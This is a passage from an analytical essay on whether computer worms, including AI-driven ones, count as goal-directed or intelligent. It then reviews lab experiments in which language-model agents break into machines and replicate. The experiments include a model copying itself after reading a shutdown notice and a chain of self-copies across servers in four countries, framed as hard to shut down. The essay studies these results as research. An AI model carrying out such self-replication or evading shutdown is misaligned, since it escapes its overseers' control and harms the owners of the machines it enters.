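Each step has a mechanism that determines its outcome. For the first step, it is the worm's rule for choosing attacks, and for the second, it is the set of facts about which attacks work on which machines. The test is to change those facts, say by patching a flaw everywhere, and see whether the rule changes in response. If it does, the causal graph gets an extra arrow from those facts to the rule.

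Slammer alone has no such arrow, because it keeps sending the same copies after the patch. The arrow appears if we include the programmer, who would have written a different worm had they known that the flaw was closed. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about a thermostat. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat behaves as before, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. All of Slammer's adaptation took place before its release. The AI worm has the arrow itself, because it can discover that an attack no longer works and try another without its makers' help.

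However, Kenton and colleagues say that a policy produced by reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward, is generally not an agent once training ends, because the policy is then fixed. The AI worm's weights are also fixed, so whether its policy can change depends on the level of description, as its adaptability did under Floridi and Sanders's definition.

The mouse learns over many trials, which suggests a test for the worm. Suppose the worm attacks a hundred machines after the patch. If notes from its early failures lead it to drop the useless attack on later machines, it has adapted in the same sense as the mouse. If it still begins every attempt with that attack, it has adapted only within each attempt, and the case for calling it an agent is weaker.

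The causal test can also show what a system is aiming at. If cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adapting to how slippery the ice is, so reaching a particular square was only a means of getting cheese. An experimenter could run the same test on the AI worm by preventing captured machines from running new copies and letting the worm detect this. If the worm then stopped adapting its attacks, it had been capturing machines in order to copy itself. If it kept inventing new attacks, capturing machines was at least part of its aim.

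### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

The causal test gives a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, wanted a quantity, and they built it from Dennett's idea. Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it 80 percent of the time. An observer with no idea what the mouse wants gives each direction a probability of one half. An observer who knows that the mouse likes cheese, and knows how reliable it is, gives the direction of the cheese 0.8. The measure is the average improvement in the logarithm of the probability given to what the mouse actually does:

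0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores ln 2, or about 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that moves at random scores zero.

The measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness because of how it models a system of limited skill. Of all the behaviors that achieve the goal to a given degree, it uses the most random one, which adds no assumptions beyond the goal and the level of success. A system always scores zero for a goal it cannot affect. Easy goals produce low scores even when the system achieves them perfectly, because success is then weak evidence that the system was trying. Oddly, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it.

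For Slammer, the answer depends on what we count as its decision. If the decision is which address to send to, Slammer scores about zero for the goal of infecting machines, because its choice of address has nothing to do with where the vulnerable machines are. If the decision is whether to send at all, Slammer gets the maximum score, because sending is the only way to infect anything and Slammer always sends. Once every machine has the patch, sending can't infect anything, so that score drops to zero even though the program has not changed.

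MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Their measure depends heavily on the choice of variables, and it describes how a system behaves under the observed conditions. They suggest that changing those conditions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate true goals from ones that only happen to fit the observed behavior.

They also prove a theorem relevant to worms built for a further purpose. When an action can affect a final result only through an intermediate step, the system must appear at least as goal-directed towards that step as towards the result. Suppose a criminal's worm can earn money only by infecting machines. Its behaviour will then be at least as good evidence of an aim to infect machines as of an aim to make money. A high score for spreading therefore cannot show that a worm spreads for the sake of spreading.

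### How much depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such test can be objective. They rely partly on odd examples, such as a mouse in a maze with no cheese, where wandering is as good a strategy as any. MacDermott and colleagues can answer this example, since such a mouse scores zero on their measure.

Their point about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. The mouse might want this cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Similarly, the AI worm might be aiming to copy itself, to copy itself within this network, or to finish the task in its instructions, and its behaviour in any one test may fit all three.

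They also object that the standard models assume a single agent in a passive environment. If two mice compete for the cheese, each has to reason about what the other will do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. A worm's environment includes people who try to stop it and change their defences as it changes its attacks. The assumption therefore fails on the open internet, though it is harmless in a laboratory network without defenders.

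Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that calling something an agent requires first deciding where its boundary lies, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. They call these decisions a reference frame and describe the choice among frames as arbitrary. Without some limit on which goals are meaningful, even a rock counts as having a goal, such as convincing everybody that it is a rock.

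They are right that the answer depends on the frame. Slammer fails the causal test by itself but passes it if we draw the boundary to include its programmer. But some frames are better than others. To predict what will happen after a patch, we should draw the boundary around whatever can still respond to the patch, which leaves out a programmer who has stopped working on the worm. Within that boundary, the AI worm responds and Slammer doesn't, whether we describe the aim as copying, infecting or finishing a task.

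### Reaching a target despite disturbance

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, looks at whole physical systems rather than particular programs, and doesn't begin by dividing them into an agent and its surroundings. An optimizing system is defined there as one that moves towards a small set of target states from any of a much larger set of starting states, and still gets there if something disturbs it along the way.

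One example is a program that calculates the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess midway, the program still arrives at the right answer. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also qualifies, though only weakly, since a small barrier would stop it. A satellite does not qualify, because after a push it stays in its new orbit. A bottle cap does not qualify either, because it keeps water in a bottle but does not bring back water that has escaped.

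A Slammer outbreak qualifies because, from almost any starting point with one running copy, it moved towards a state in which nearly every vulnerable machine was infected. If people restarted some of the machines without patching them, the remaining copies could infect them again. No copy kept track of the outbreak as a whole. Flint's example of a tree is similar, because a tree regrows after losing a branch, although no part of it directs the growth. PlugX qualifies more weakly. An old USB drive can reinfect a cleaned computer, but a copy on a drive in a drawer stays where it is, like the bottle cap.

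Flint also asks how easily a small change can give a system a different target. A few changes to a robot's memory can make it move a vase to a different place, whereas a tree would need the same genetic change in all its cells. Slammer is like the tree, because changing an outbreak's target would mean altering every copy. PlugX is closer to the robot, because whoever controls the address it reports to can redirect every copy. Changing BobClaw's target takes only a new sentence in a text file.

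This definition is useful for outbreaks, but meeting it doesn't show that a worm has a goal. Flint treats goal-directed agents as a small subset of optimizing systems, and the tree as an optimizing system outside that subset. Kenton and colleagues add that the definition doesn't identify which part of an optimizing system is the agent. It also requires a "small" target, and whether a target is small depends on how one counts possible states. *Defining optimization* notes that researchers still have no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system.

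### Purposes from a history of selection

The philosophers Larry Wright and Ruth Millikan explained a thing's purpose by its history. Wright argued in the 1970s that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts pump blood and make noise, but only pumping is their function, because it explains why animals have hearts. In the 1980s, Millikan developed a theory on which a thing's purpose comes from what its ancestors did that got them copied. A thing can therefore have a purpose it rarely achieves. Most sperm never reach an egg, and most of Slammer's packets never reached a vulnerable machine.

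On this view, the purpose of Slammer's sending loop is to spread the worm. Its author included it to do that, and each later copy existed because the loop in earlier copies had worked. In Tierra, by contrast, nobody chose how the later programs copy themselves. When a random change made a program copy itself more successfully, its descendants became common, and by Millikan's standard the changed instructions acquired a purpose that no author gave them. The first copy of BobClaw gets its purpose only from Alice, but a line in BobClaw's files could later acquire a purpose the way Tierra's instructions did, if copies with that line spread more than copies without it.

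But purposes of this kind make no difference to what a program does now. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing an exact double of him. Similarly, suppose a faulty disk happened to write out the 376 bytes of Slammer. The resulting program would have no author or ancestors, and so no purpose on this account, but it would spread exactly as Slammer did. A history of selection can explain why a worm exists and why it is good at spreading, but we can't use it to predict how the worm will respond when spreading gets harder.

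### Where the accounts disagree

The table shows whether the software aims at spreading under each account. The entries are inferences from the definitions, not experimental results, and they apply to the case where Alice has told BobClaw to copy itself.

| Account | Slammer | Tierra program | PlugX | Agent-file replicator | AI worm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
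| Orseau and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues, software alone | No | No, but the lineage may | No | Probably | Probably |
| Kenton and colleagues, software and makers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MacDermott and colleagues | Zero or maximum score | Above zero | Above zero | Above zero | Above zero |
| Flint | Yes, as an outbreak | Yes, as a population | Weakly, as a population | Yes, until the copy runs | Yes |
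| Selected purposes | Yes, from its author | Yes, from its ancestors | Yes, from its author | Yes, from Alice | Yes, from its makers |

The accounts of goal-directedness conflict most over Slammer. Those on which it aims at spreading are about why the program exists or what the whole outbreak tends to do, and those on which it doesn't are about how one copy works. All of them can be right about their own subject, but only dependence on the outcome fits the definition of goal-directedness at the start of this section. Slammer lacks that dependence, so it did not aim at spreading, although its author did.

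The causal test also conflicts with the intentional stance, though both probably count the AI worm as goal-directed. AlphaGo's list of numbers is an excellent candidate for the intentional stance, but it is a fixed policy of the kind Kenton and colleagues exclude. The AI worm passes the causal test only if its notes and its reactions to failure count as changes of policy. That seems reasonable, because these are what change when an attack stops working.

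### A goal from the author, the prompt or the system itself

Even if the AI worm is goal-directed, the goal may not be its own. Slammer's author wrote the aim of spreading into the code, and removing that aim would mean writing a different program. BobClaw aimed to copy itself because a prompt told it to, and Alice could have asked for a weather report instead. Another system might keep its goal when the prompt changes and go on copying itself even after Alice asked for the weather.

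MacDermott and colleagues' measure can separate the last two. In another invented example, a system is prompted to copy itself in fifty runs and not to copy itself in fifty others. An obedient system copies itself only in the first fifty, so it scores zero for the goal of copying itself and 0.69, the maximum, for the goal of following the prompt. A system with its own goal of copying itself would do so in all hundred runs, and its scores would be reversed. If every prompt asked for copying, both systems would copy themselves every time, and the test could not distinguish them.

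Most experiments on language models have studied goals in the prompt. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked how fully a model uses its abilities for a goal it has been given:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

In an invented example, random attacks would capture 2 machines, an AI worm has the skills to capture 12, and it captures 7. Its score is (7 − 2) / (12 − 2) = 0.5. Another worm that captured 7 machines because it could do no better would score 1. The formula distinguishes a lack of effort from a lack of skill, which a count of infections cannot do.

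In the experiments, models built towers from blocks whose heights they could measure only imprecisely. The researchers tested each skill separately, calculated how well a model could do if it used all of them, and compared that with how well it did. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and went ahead without doing so. Models did somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that their answer didn't matter. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the method still applies.

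The researchers did not measure goals that a model gets from its training, such as being helpful or keeping its answers short. These can compete with the goal in the prompt. The model that often refused the opening task in Air and colleagues' replication tests may be an example. Its tendency to refuse persisted despite the prompt, but it was not a tendency to spread.

Behaviour can also mislead by suggesting a goal that nobody gave. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model cross a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and got through every time. When they removed the door but left the key, now useless, the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were towards the key. The model more likely did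 this because the key looked like something a person would need than because it had a goal of collecting keys.

For this reason they also trained small programs, called probes, to read the model's internal activity. The probes recovered the moves the model was planning and a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the model and the goal. The model's actions mostly fitted this map, even where they were wrong for the real grid. A similar study of an AI worm could show whether it represents making another copy as a goal or is only working through the next step in its instructions.

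BobClaw makes it harder to distinguish a goal given in a prompt from one the system keeps. If it writes "make more copies" in its long-term memory file, that goal will remain when Alice makes a new request, because the harness feeds the file to the model in every session. Alice can delete the text, unless BobClaw is running on a server that nobody else can reach. Similarly, an AI worm that carries its prompt from machine to machine may get its goal entirely from that prompt, but once nobody can edit the prompt, the goal is as fixed as one written into Slammer's code.

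## Intelligence: how a worm scores on the main definitions

Slammer infected most vulnerable machines within ten minutes, yet few people would call it intelligent, because it could do only one thing. Having a goal, or seeming to have one, is little evidence of how well a system would cope if its circumstances changed. Two well-known definitions of intelligence are meant to capture that ability, one based on how well a system performs across many environments and the other on how efficiently it learns.

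### Success across many environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and looked for what they had in common. They concluded that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
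- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1.
- E is the set of environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.
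- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights are necessary because there are infinitely many environments, which cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter based the weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, so simpler environments count for more. Something long can still be simple. A string of a trillion zeros has a very short description, but a random string of the same length almost certainly does not.

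Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because nobody can calculate K in general. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, but some programs run forever, and no general method can identify all the ones that do. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as "only asymptotically computable", meaning that calculations can approach the true value but never reach it. A practical test would have to sample a limited number of environments. K also depends on the computer language used for the descriptions, and changing the language can reverse the ranking of two agents.

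### A worked example with three networks

Suppose only three environments exist, all computer networks, and the reward is the share of machines a worm captures. Every machine in the uniform network has the same flaw. The machines in the password network have weak passwords, and those in the mixed network each have a different weakness. The complexities in the table are unrealistically small, since Slammer's code alone takes up 3,008 bits, but they keep the arithmetic simple.

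| Network | K | Weight | Fixed-code worm's reward | Weighted | AI worm's reward | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Password | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.063 |
| Mixed | 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.031 |
| Total | | | | 0.225 | | 0.219 |

The fixed-code worm scores slightly higher than the AI worm, even though it fails completely in two of the three networks, because it succeeds in the simplest one, which counts for more than the other two together. A fixed-code worm written for the password network instead would have scored only 0.113. The fixed-code worm's lead also depends on the small number of networks. If we add another with a complexity of 5 bits, where the AI worm again captures half the machines and the fixed-code worm captures none, the AI worm moves ahead with 0.234.

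The full measure includes infinitely many environments, so specialized systems score poorly. Legg and Hutter's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a strong player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. Slammer would likewise be useless in a different environment until people reprogrammed it.

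The full measure is still a poor guide to how dangerous a worm is. Real networks are so complex that the measure gives them almost no weight, and most of a high score comes from simple environments, such as a game of guessing how many of two tossed coins will land heads. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Defenders have a practical reason to reject it too, because they care about how common each kind of network is. If the three networks were equally common, the fixed-code worm would average 0.3 and the AI worm 0.5.

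The score depends just as much on the choice of reward. If the reward were the share of machines left alone, a program that did nothing would get the highest possible total, 0.44. If only copies made in the first ten minutes counted, a worm as fast as Slammer would keep nearly all of its score, but the AI worm, whose test runs lasted a week, would get almost nothing.

If the reward were the number of flaws repaired, both worms would score zero as they stand. But Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and patch weaknesses, and much of its skill would carry over, while nothing useful in Slammer would. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the agent receives the reward as a signal and can learn from it what to aim for. Neither worm receives such a signal, so "copies made" is a standard an observer chose.

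### Efficiency in learning new skills

Legg and Hutter deliberately leave computing resources out of their definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. By the same reasoning, Slammer's small size of 376 bytes does not raise its score.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in the use of built-in knowledge and practice. A system is more intelligent if it needs less of either to become good at tasks that neither it nor its developer has met before. Skill alone is therefore weak evidence of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have been able to learn it, but a chess program's skill may come entirely from its programmers. When an engineer writes a solution into a program, Chollet says, "the only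 intelligence at work here is the engineer's".

Chollet calls the relevant knowledge that a system starts with its priors. Let H(S) be the length of the shortest program that does a task well enough, and H(S | system) the length of the shortest program that can produce this solution from what the system already contains:

priors = [H(S) − H(S | system)] / H(S)

Slammer already contains a solution to the task of spreading through machines with the flaw it exploits, so its priors for that task are close to 1 and it has nothing left to learn. A worm with a thousand built-in exploits would have priors close to 1 for a thousand tasks. It could score far better than Slammer in a larger version of the three-network example, but it would count as hardly any more intelligent on Chollet's definition. Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI worm meets an unfamiliar machine, and the shortest attack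 on it takes 3,000 bits to describe, but only 1,200 bits given what the worm already contains. The worm's priors are then (3,000 − 1,200) / 3,000 = 0.6, and it must learn the rest.

Training data can also produce skill without much intelligence. Chollet points out that a big enough table of past situations, with a rule for finding the closest match, could master any video game. In 2019 he thought the deep-learning systems of the time worked much like such a table. An AI worm's language model was probably trained on many published exploits, so its successes against familiar flaws are weak evidence of intelligence.

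*On the Measure of Intelligence* also introduced a series of puzzle tests called ARC. The latest version, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), counts how many actions a system needs to solve an environment it has never seen and compares the result with human performance. For a worm, the equivalent would be the number of commands it needs to break into an unfamiliar machine. Defenders would want to know this number because every failed command gives them another chance to detect the worm.

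Counting captured machines would miss differences in efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC results, found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency. However, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a test of this kind may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. A worm that needs few commands may likewise be good only at breaking into computers.

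### Remote models, advisories and inherited notes

It is unclear which parts of an AI worm its successes should be attributed to. Some copies of Guan and colleagues' worm rely on a language model running on another machine. If we count that model as part of the agent, such a copy is as capable as any other. If we count it as part of the environment, the copy is a simple program with access to a capable model. Counting the model as part of the agent is more useful to a defender, because the agent then includes everything the next attack depends on. Blocking one GPU machine may not be enough, since the worm can redirect its queries to others.

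Part of the worm's apparent intelligence is in its harness. Guan and colleagues found that the model tended to persist with attacks that could not work, so they wrote code that counts failures and makes it try something else. Other code turns common error messages into plain advice. The worm's habit of changing course after a failure counted in favour of its being goal-directed, but that habit comes partly from a rule its makers wrote. On Chollet's view, they get the credit for that rule, though the model still has to come up with the next attack.

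The worm can also look up published security advisories, including some that appeared after its model was trained. If an advisory only identifies a flaw in a program, the worm has to work out how to exploit it, but if the advisory gives full instructions, as in some of Guan and colleagues' tests, the worm only has to adapt them to the target machine. Chollet counts relevant new information as experience, so the worm deserves less credit for the same success when the instructions are more detailed.

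A new copy of the worm starts with notes from earlier copies. These notes count as priors for the new copy, but as experience for the population that gathered them. Copies share the passwords they find, so one may log in to a machine on its first attempt because another found the password elsewhere. Someone who saw only that login would overestimate the copy's intelligence.

Human intelligence also depends heavily on inheritance. Dennett (2009), in *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"*, argues that language lets people quickly acquire abilities "designed elsewhere at earlier times" without repeating the trial and error. It would be unfair to deny that a worm is intelligent merely because it had help, and a better test is what it can do when that help is no longer enough.

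### Competence without comprehension

Dennett uses the phrase "competence without comprehension" for success that does not require understanding. A cuckoo chick gets more food by pushing its host's eggs out of the nest, but it does not need to know why this works. The Slammer worm likewise spread even though nothing in its code represented why sending copies was useful.

Whoever wrote Slammer did understand it, however. Dennett compares a lobster trap with the food sieve of a caddis fly larva. There are good reasons for both designs, but only the trap was made by someone who had those reasons in mind. Slammer is like the trap in this respect, while the evolved programs in Tierra are like the sieve.

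Dennett thinks comprehension comes in degrees. He argues that as a system grows more competent, it becomes less convincing to say that it understands nothing. PlugX needs no understanding to detect a USB drive and copy itself there. It is harder to say that an AI worm needs none when it finds its installation blocked, works out which permission is missing and finds a way around the problem.

Critics object that language models only imitate reasoning. The linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues called them "stochastic parrots", which repeat patterns from their training text without understanding it. *Grandes modelos de lenguaje* (2025) describes a thought experiment of Bender's that resembles Searle's. A person who knows no Thai, locked in a library of Thai books, might learn to give plausible replies but would never understand the language. *Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) argues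 that language models cannot connect words to definite concepts.

This argument is weaker for a worm than for a chatbot. The person in the library cannot test guesses about what words mean, but a worm's commands have effects on a real machine. Many of the things its words refer to, such as files and passwords, are on that machine. The worm can check a guess about what a file contains by opening it.

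We can also test the objection that a worm only imitates, because an imitator should do well against machines that resemble published examples and badly against others. The AI worm's success against newly published flaws is evidence against the simplest version of the objection, though weaker evidence where the worm had instructions to follow.

A failure does not always show that an ability is missing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, an underlying ability, and performance, its use on a particular occasion. A child may fail a test about other people's beliefs because she misunderstands the question. Similarly, a worm may choose the right attack but fail because of a typing error.

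Good prediction doesn't prove understanding. A model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it, but compression may only store existing knowledge in less space. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) gives the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who would not have understood the heavens any better just because someone found a shorter way to write down what he knew. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that current models have considerable functional understanding in limited domains but lack the bodies and continuous learning that support human understanding.

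Someone defending computers against a worm can ignore most of this dispute. Legg and Hutter reply to Searle that if understanding makes no difference to what a system can do, it has no practical importance, and if it does, a performance test will detect it. They give the same reply to the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine that holds conversations by looking up every answer in a huge table. A worm with a table of working attacks for every possible machine would be disastrous even though it understood nothing.

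The objection would matter if it revealed something the worm cannot do. If the worm could only repeat attacks from its training text, defenders could stop it by setting up their machines in ways that no text describes. They should test this defense before relying on it, because a worm with many copies can make many attempts.

### Intelligence without goals, and goals without much intelligence

*Six misconceptions about large language models* warns against treating competence as evidence of agency. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that would be very competent but have no agency. It would develop theories to explain data and use them to answer questions with probabilities. If someone asked it which machine a worm would probably attack next, it would give an estimate but would not try to help or stop the worm.

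Scientist AI is a proposal, so it shows only that intelligence without goals is conceivable, not that it is easy to build. Bengio and colleagues take seriously the risk that agency could emerge in such a system, and one of their precautions is a training objective that does not depend on the system's effects in the world. People could also add agency from outside, for example with a harness that repeatedly queries the system for the command most likely to break into a machine and then runs it.

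Legg and Hutter's definition obscures the possibility of intelligence without goals because it measures success at achieving them. They accept that a system might be intelligent without an objective, but say that its intelligence would be unobservable. That is too strong, since anyone could check Scientist AI's predictions. Chollet's definition handles the case better because it does not depend on whether a system sets its own goals, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes.

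In the opposite case, a worm has five built-in attacks and records how often each one works. It uses the most successful attack nine times out of ten and otherwise picks one at random. Legg and Hutter describe a simple learner of this kind and rank it above Deep Blue, because the learner can use simple patterns in many environments. The worm can use the method only to choose among its attacks, but that is enough to pursue a goal. If defenders fix the flaw that its most successful attack relies on, its record for that attack gets worse and it switches to another without its author's help. But if defenders fix all five flaws, the worm will keep choosing among five useless attacks, because it can't create new ones.

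## What language models add to self-replication: the experiments

A worm that uses a language model might come up with new attacks instead of being limited to a built-in set. To spread, it has to get into a new machine, transfer everything the new copy needs, and start that copy so that it can do the same. In late 2024 researchers had systems that could do the copying, and by the middle of 2026 they had systems that did all three steps in a laboratory.

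### Copying without having to break in

Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported in December 2024 that two open-weight models could make running copies of themselves when told to. Llama-3.1-70B succeeded in 50 percent of trials and Qwen2.5-72B in 90 percent. Each copied itself to a separate filesystem it could already use, so neither had to break into anything. Copying files and starting a program on a machine one controls is routine system administration, so the result mainly showed that these models had become competent at this kind of work.

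*Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* criticises gaps in the paper's statistics, but also notes that both models were weaker than the best ones of the time. That makes the result more worrying, since stronger models could probably do the same. In March 2025, Pan and colleagues tested 32 systems, again with access to the target, and 11 copied themselves. Air and colleagues single out Qwen2.5-32B, which copied itself 70 percent of the time with less than half as many parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) as the Qwen model in the first paper.

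In another test, Pan and colleagues left a file on the computer announcing the permanent shutdown of the old version of the system because of its self-replication risk. The file contained no instruction to make a copy, but in some runs the system copied itself elsewhere. The file's mention of self-replication may have prompted the copying.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the component skills separately in *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, April 2025). Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, cover obtaining resources such as computing power, getting the model's weights out, installing copies, and keeping the copies running for long periods. According to AISI, models were good at obtaining computing power, for example at navigating the websites of server rental companies, but struggled to install copies and to keep their access to the machines.

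One of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families. A model that succeeds in only 7 percent of its attempts meets this standard, because its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52. Whether it would get ten attempts depends on the task. An agent can retry an installation many times, but one failed attempt to steal weights might alert the people who guard them.

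Black and colleagues concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication, though they were improving rapidly. AISI added that a model that succeeded on every component might still fail at the whole task. For example, a model that completes each of four steps 80 percent of the time completes all four in only 41 percent of runs.

### Breaking in and copying in a single run

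Air and colleagues, at the non-profit Palisade Research, combined the steps in May 2026. They connected two simulated machines over an isolated network. An agent ran on one, and the other hosted a web application with one low-difficulty flaw. In a single prompt, they instructed the agent to break in, obtain a login and install a complete copy of a model and its harness on the target, but did not tell it what the flaw was. Some versions of the prompt presented the task as a security competition or a safety evaluation, and others gave no reason. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered queries.

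| Model | What it copied | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
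| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

Air and colleagues report success rates that leave out refusals. This is the right way to measure what a model can do once it tries, but it overstates how often a given prompt produces a copy. GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its runs, so counting refusals lowers its rate from 33 to 15 percent.

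The improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, which came out nine months later, is far too large to be chance. The 95 percent confidence intervals are about 2 to 18 percent for Opus 4 and 65 to 90 percent for Opus 4.6. The tie between GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B is much less certain, because either model's true rate could be roughly 20 to 50 percent. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Casanova-Mazet, an outside expert, says the trajectory is what is new.

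The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so the 81 percent for Opus 4.6 is the rate at which it reproduced a different model. The best result for self-replication in the strict sense is 33 percent, by Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself and ran on a single GPU.

Most failures came after the break-in. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64 percent of the runs in which it didn't refuse, but the second agent, which it had started to do the copying, found the model's files in only 26 percent. Qwen3.6-35B took control in 81 percent of runs and produced a working copy in 13 percent. These systems had more trouble moving a very large file and getting a model to run than they had with the hacking, a weakness Black and colleagues had found a year earlier.

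A low success rate hinders a worm less than it hinders most software. If 6 percent of a worm's attempts succeed, each copy needs 17 attempts on average to leave one successor, and the number of copies grows unless people remove them faster than they replicate. At 81 percent, each copy needs fewer than two attempts on average. The thirteenfold improvement between the two Claude models would therefore let a worm spread where targets are scarce, or where defenders usually catch a copy after a few attempts.

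Air and colleagues acknowledge that the targets were easy. Each had one flaw, no further defences and a GPU powerful enough to run the model, and nobody was watching the network while more than a hundred gigabytes crossed it. The break-in rates are therefore a poor guide to how often an agent would break into a well-run company's network. The copying rates are a better guide, because installing a language model on an unfamiliar machine is much the same work however the agent got in, at least until somebody notices.

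### From one copy to the next

A worm's copies must be able to make further copies. To test whether they could, Air and colleagues saved the state of a captured machine and used it to attack a new target with a different flaw. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19 percent of runs against the first target, 9 percent against the second and 6 percent against the third. Success may have declined because some of the flaws were harder to exploit. Every copy had exactly the same weights, so only the software set-up left by the previous agent could have deteriorated.

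In those runs, the researchers' software launched the attack from each new copy. In a stricter version, the agent had to launch its successor itself. Qwen3.5-122B produced two working copies in 32 runs and Qwen3.6-35B produced one in 16, a rate of about 6 percent for each.

They then rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on the Canadian machine. The model broke into the American machine, copied its own weights, harness and prompt there, and started the copy. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the next copy did the same to the Indian one. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers then stopped the experiment. According to The Decoder, Palisade said that crossing borders made no difference to the agent but would be a "jurisdictional nightmare" for anyone trying to shut it down.

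One chain is enough to show that this can happen, but not to estimate how often. If each hop had the 33 percent chance of success from the first test, and the agent got one try at each, about one chain in 27 would make three successful hops in a row. The researchers had also configured each machine so that the name in the prompt led to the next target, so no copy had to find a target on its own.

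In June 2026, Guan and colleagues at the University of Toronto reported 15 runs of a worm they had built. Each run lasted seven days on an isolated network of 33 machines that included Linux servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices. The worm's task was to spread, and nobody helped it during a run. On average it took control of 23.1 machines and installed itself on 20.4 of them, or 62 percent of the network. The longest line of descent in a run averaged about five generations and reached seven at most.

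About 37 percent of full attacks succeeded, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). If every attempt had an independent 37 percent chance of success, four attempts on each machine would capture 84 percent of the network, and the worm probably had time for many more than four in a week. It captured less than that, so some machines must have been much harder for it than others, and repeated attempts don't make up for unreliable attacks on machines where it has no real chance of success.

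### One patch is no longer enough

In 2017 WannaCry, a worm with fixed code, disrupted critical infrastructure in 150 countries by exploiting a single flaw, according to the Toronto group's blog, CleverHans. Anyone who had installed the patch was safe from it. The Toronto group's own worm has no fixed list of flaws to patch.

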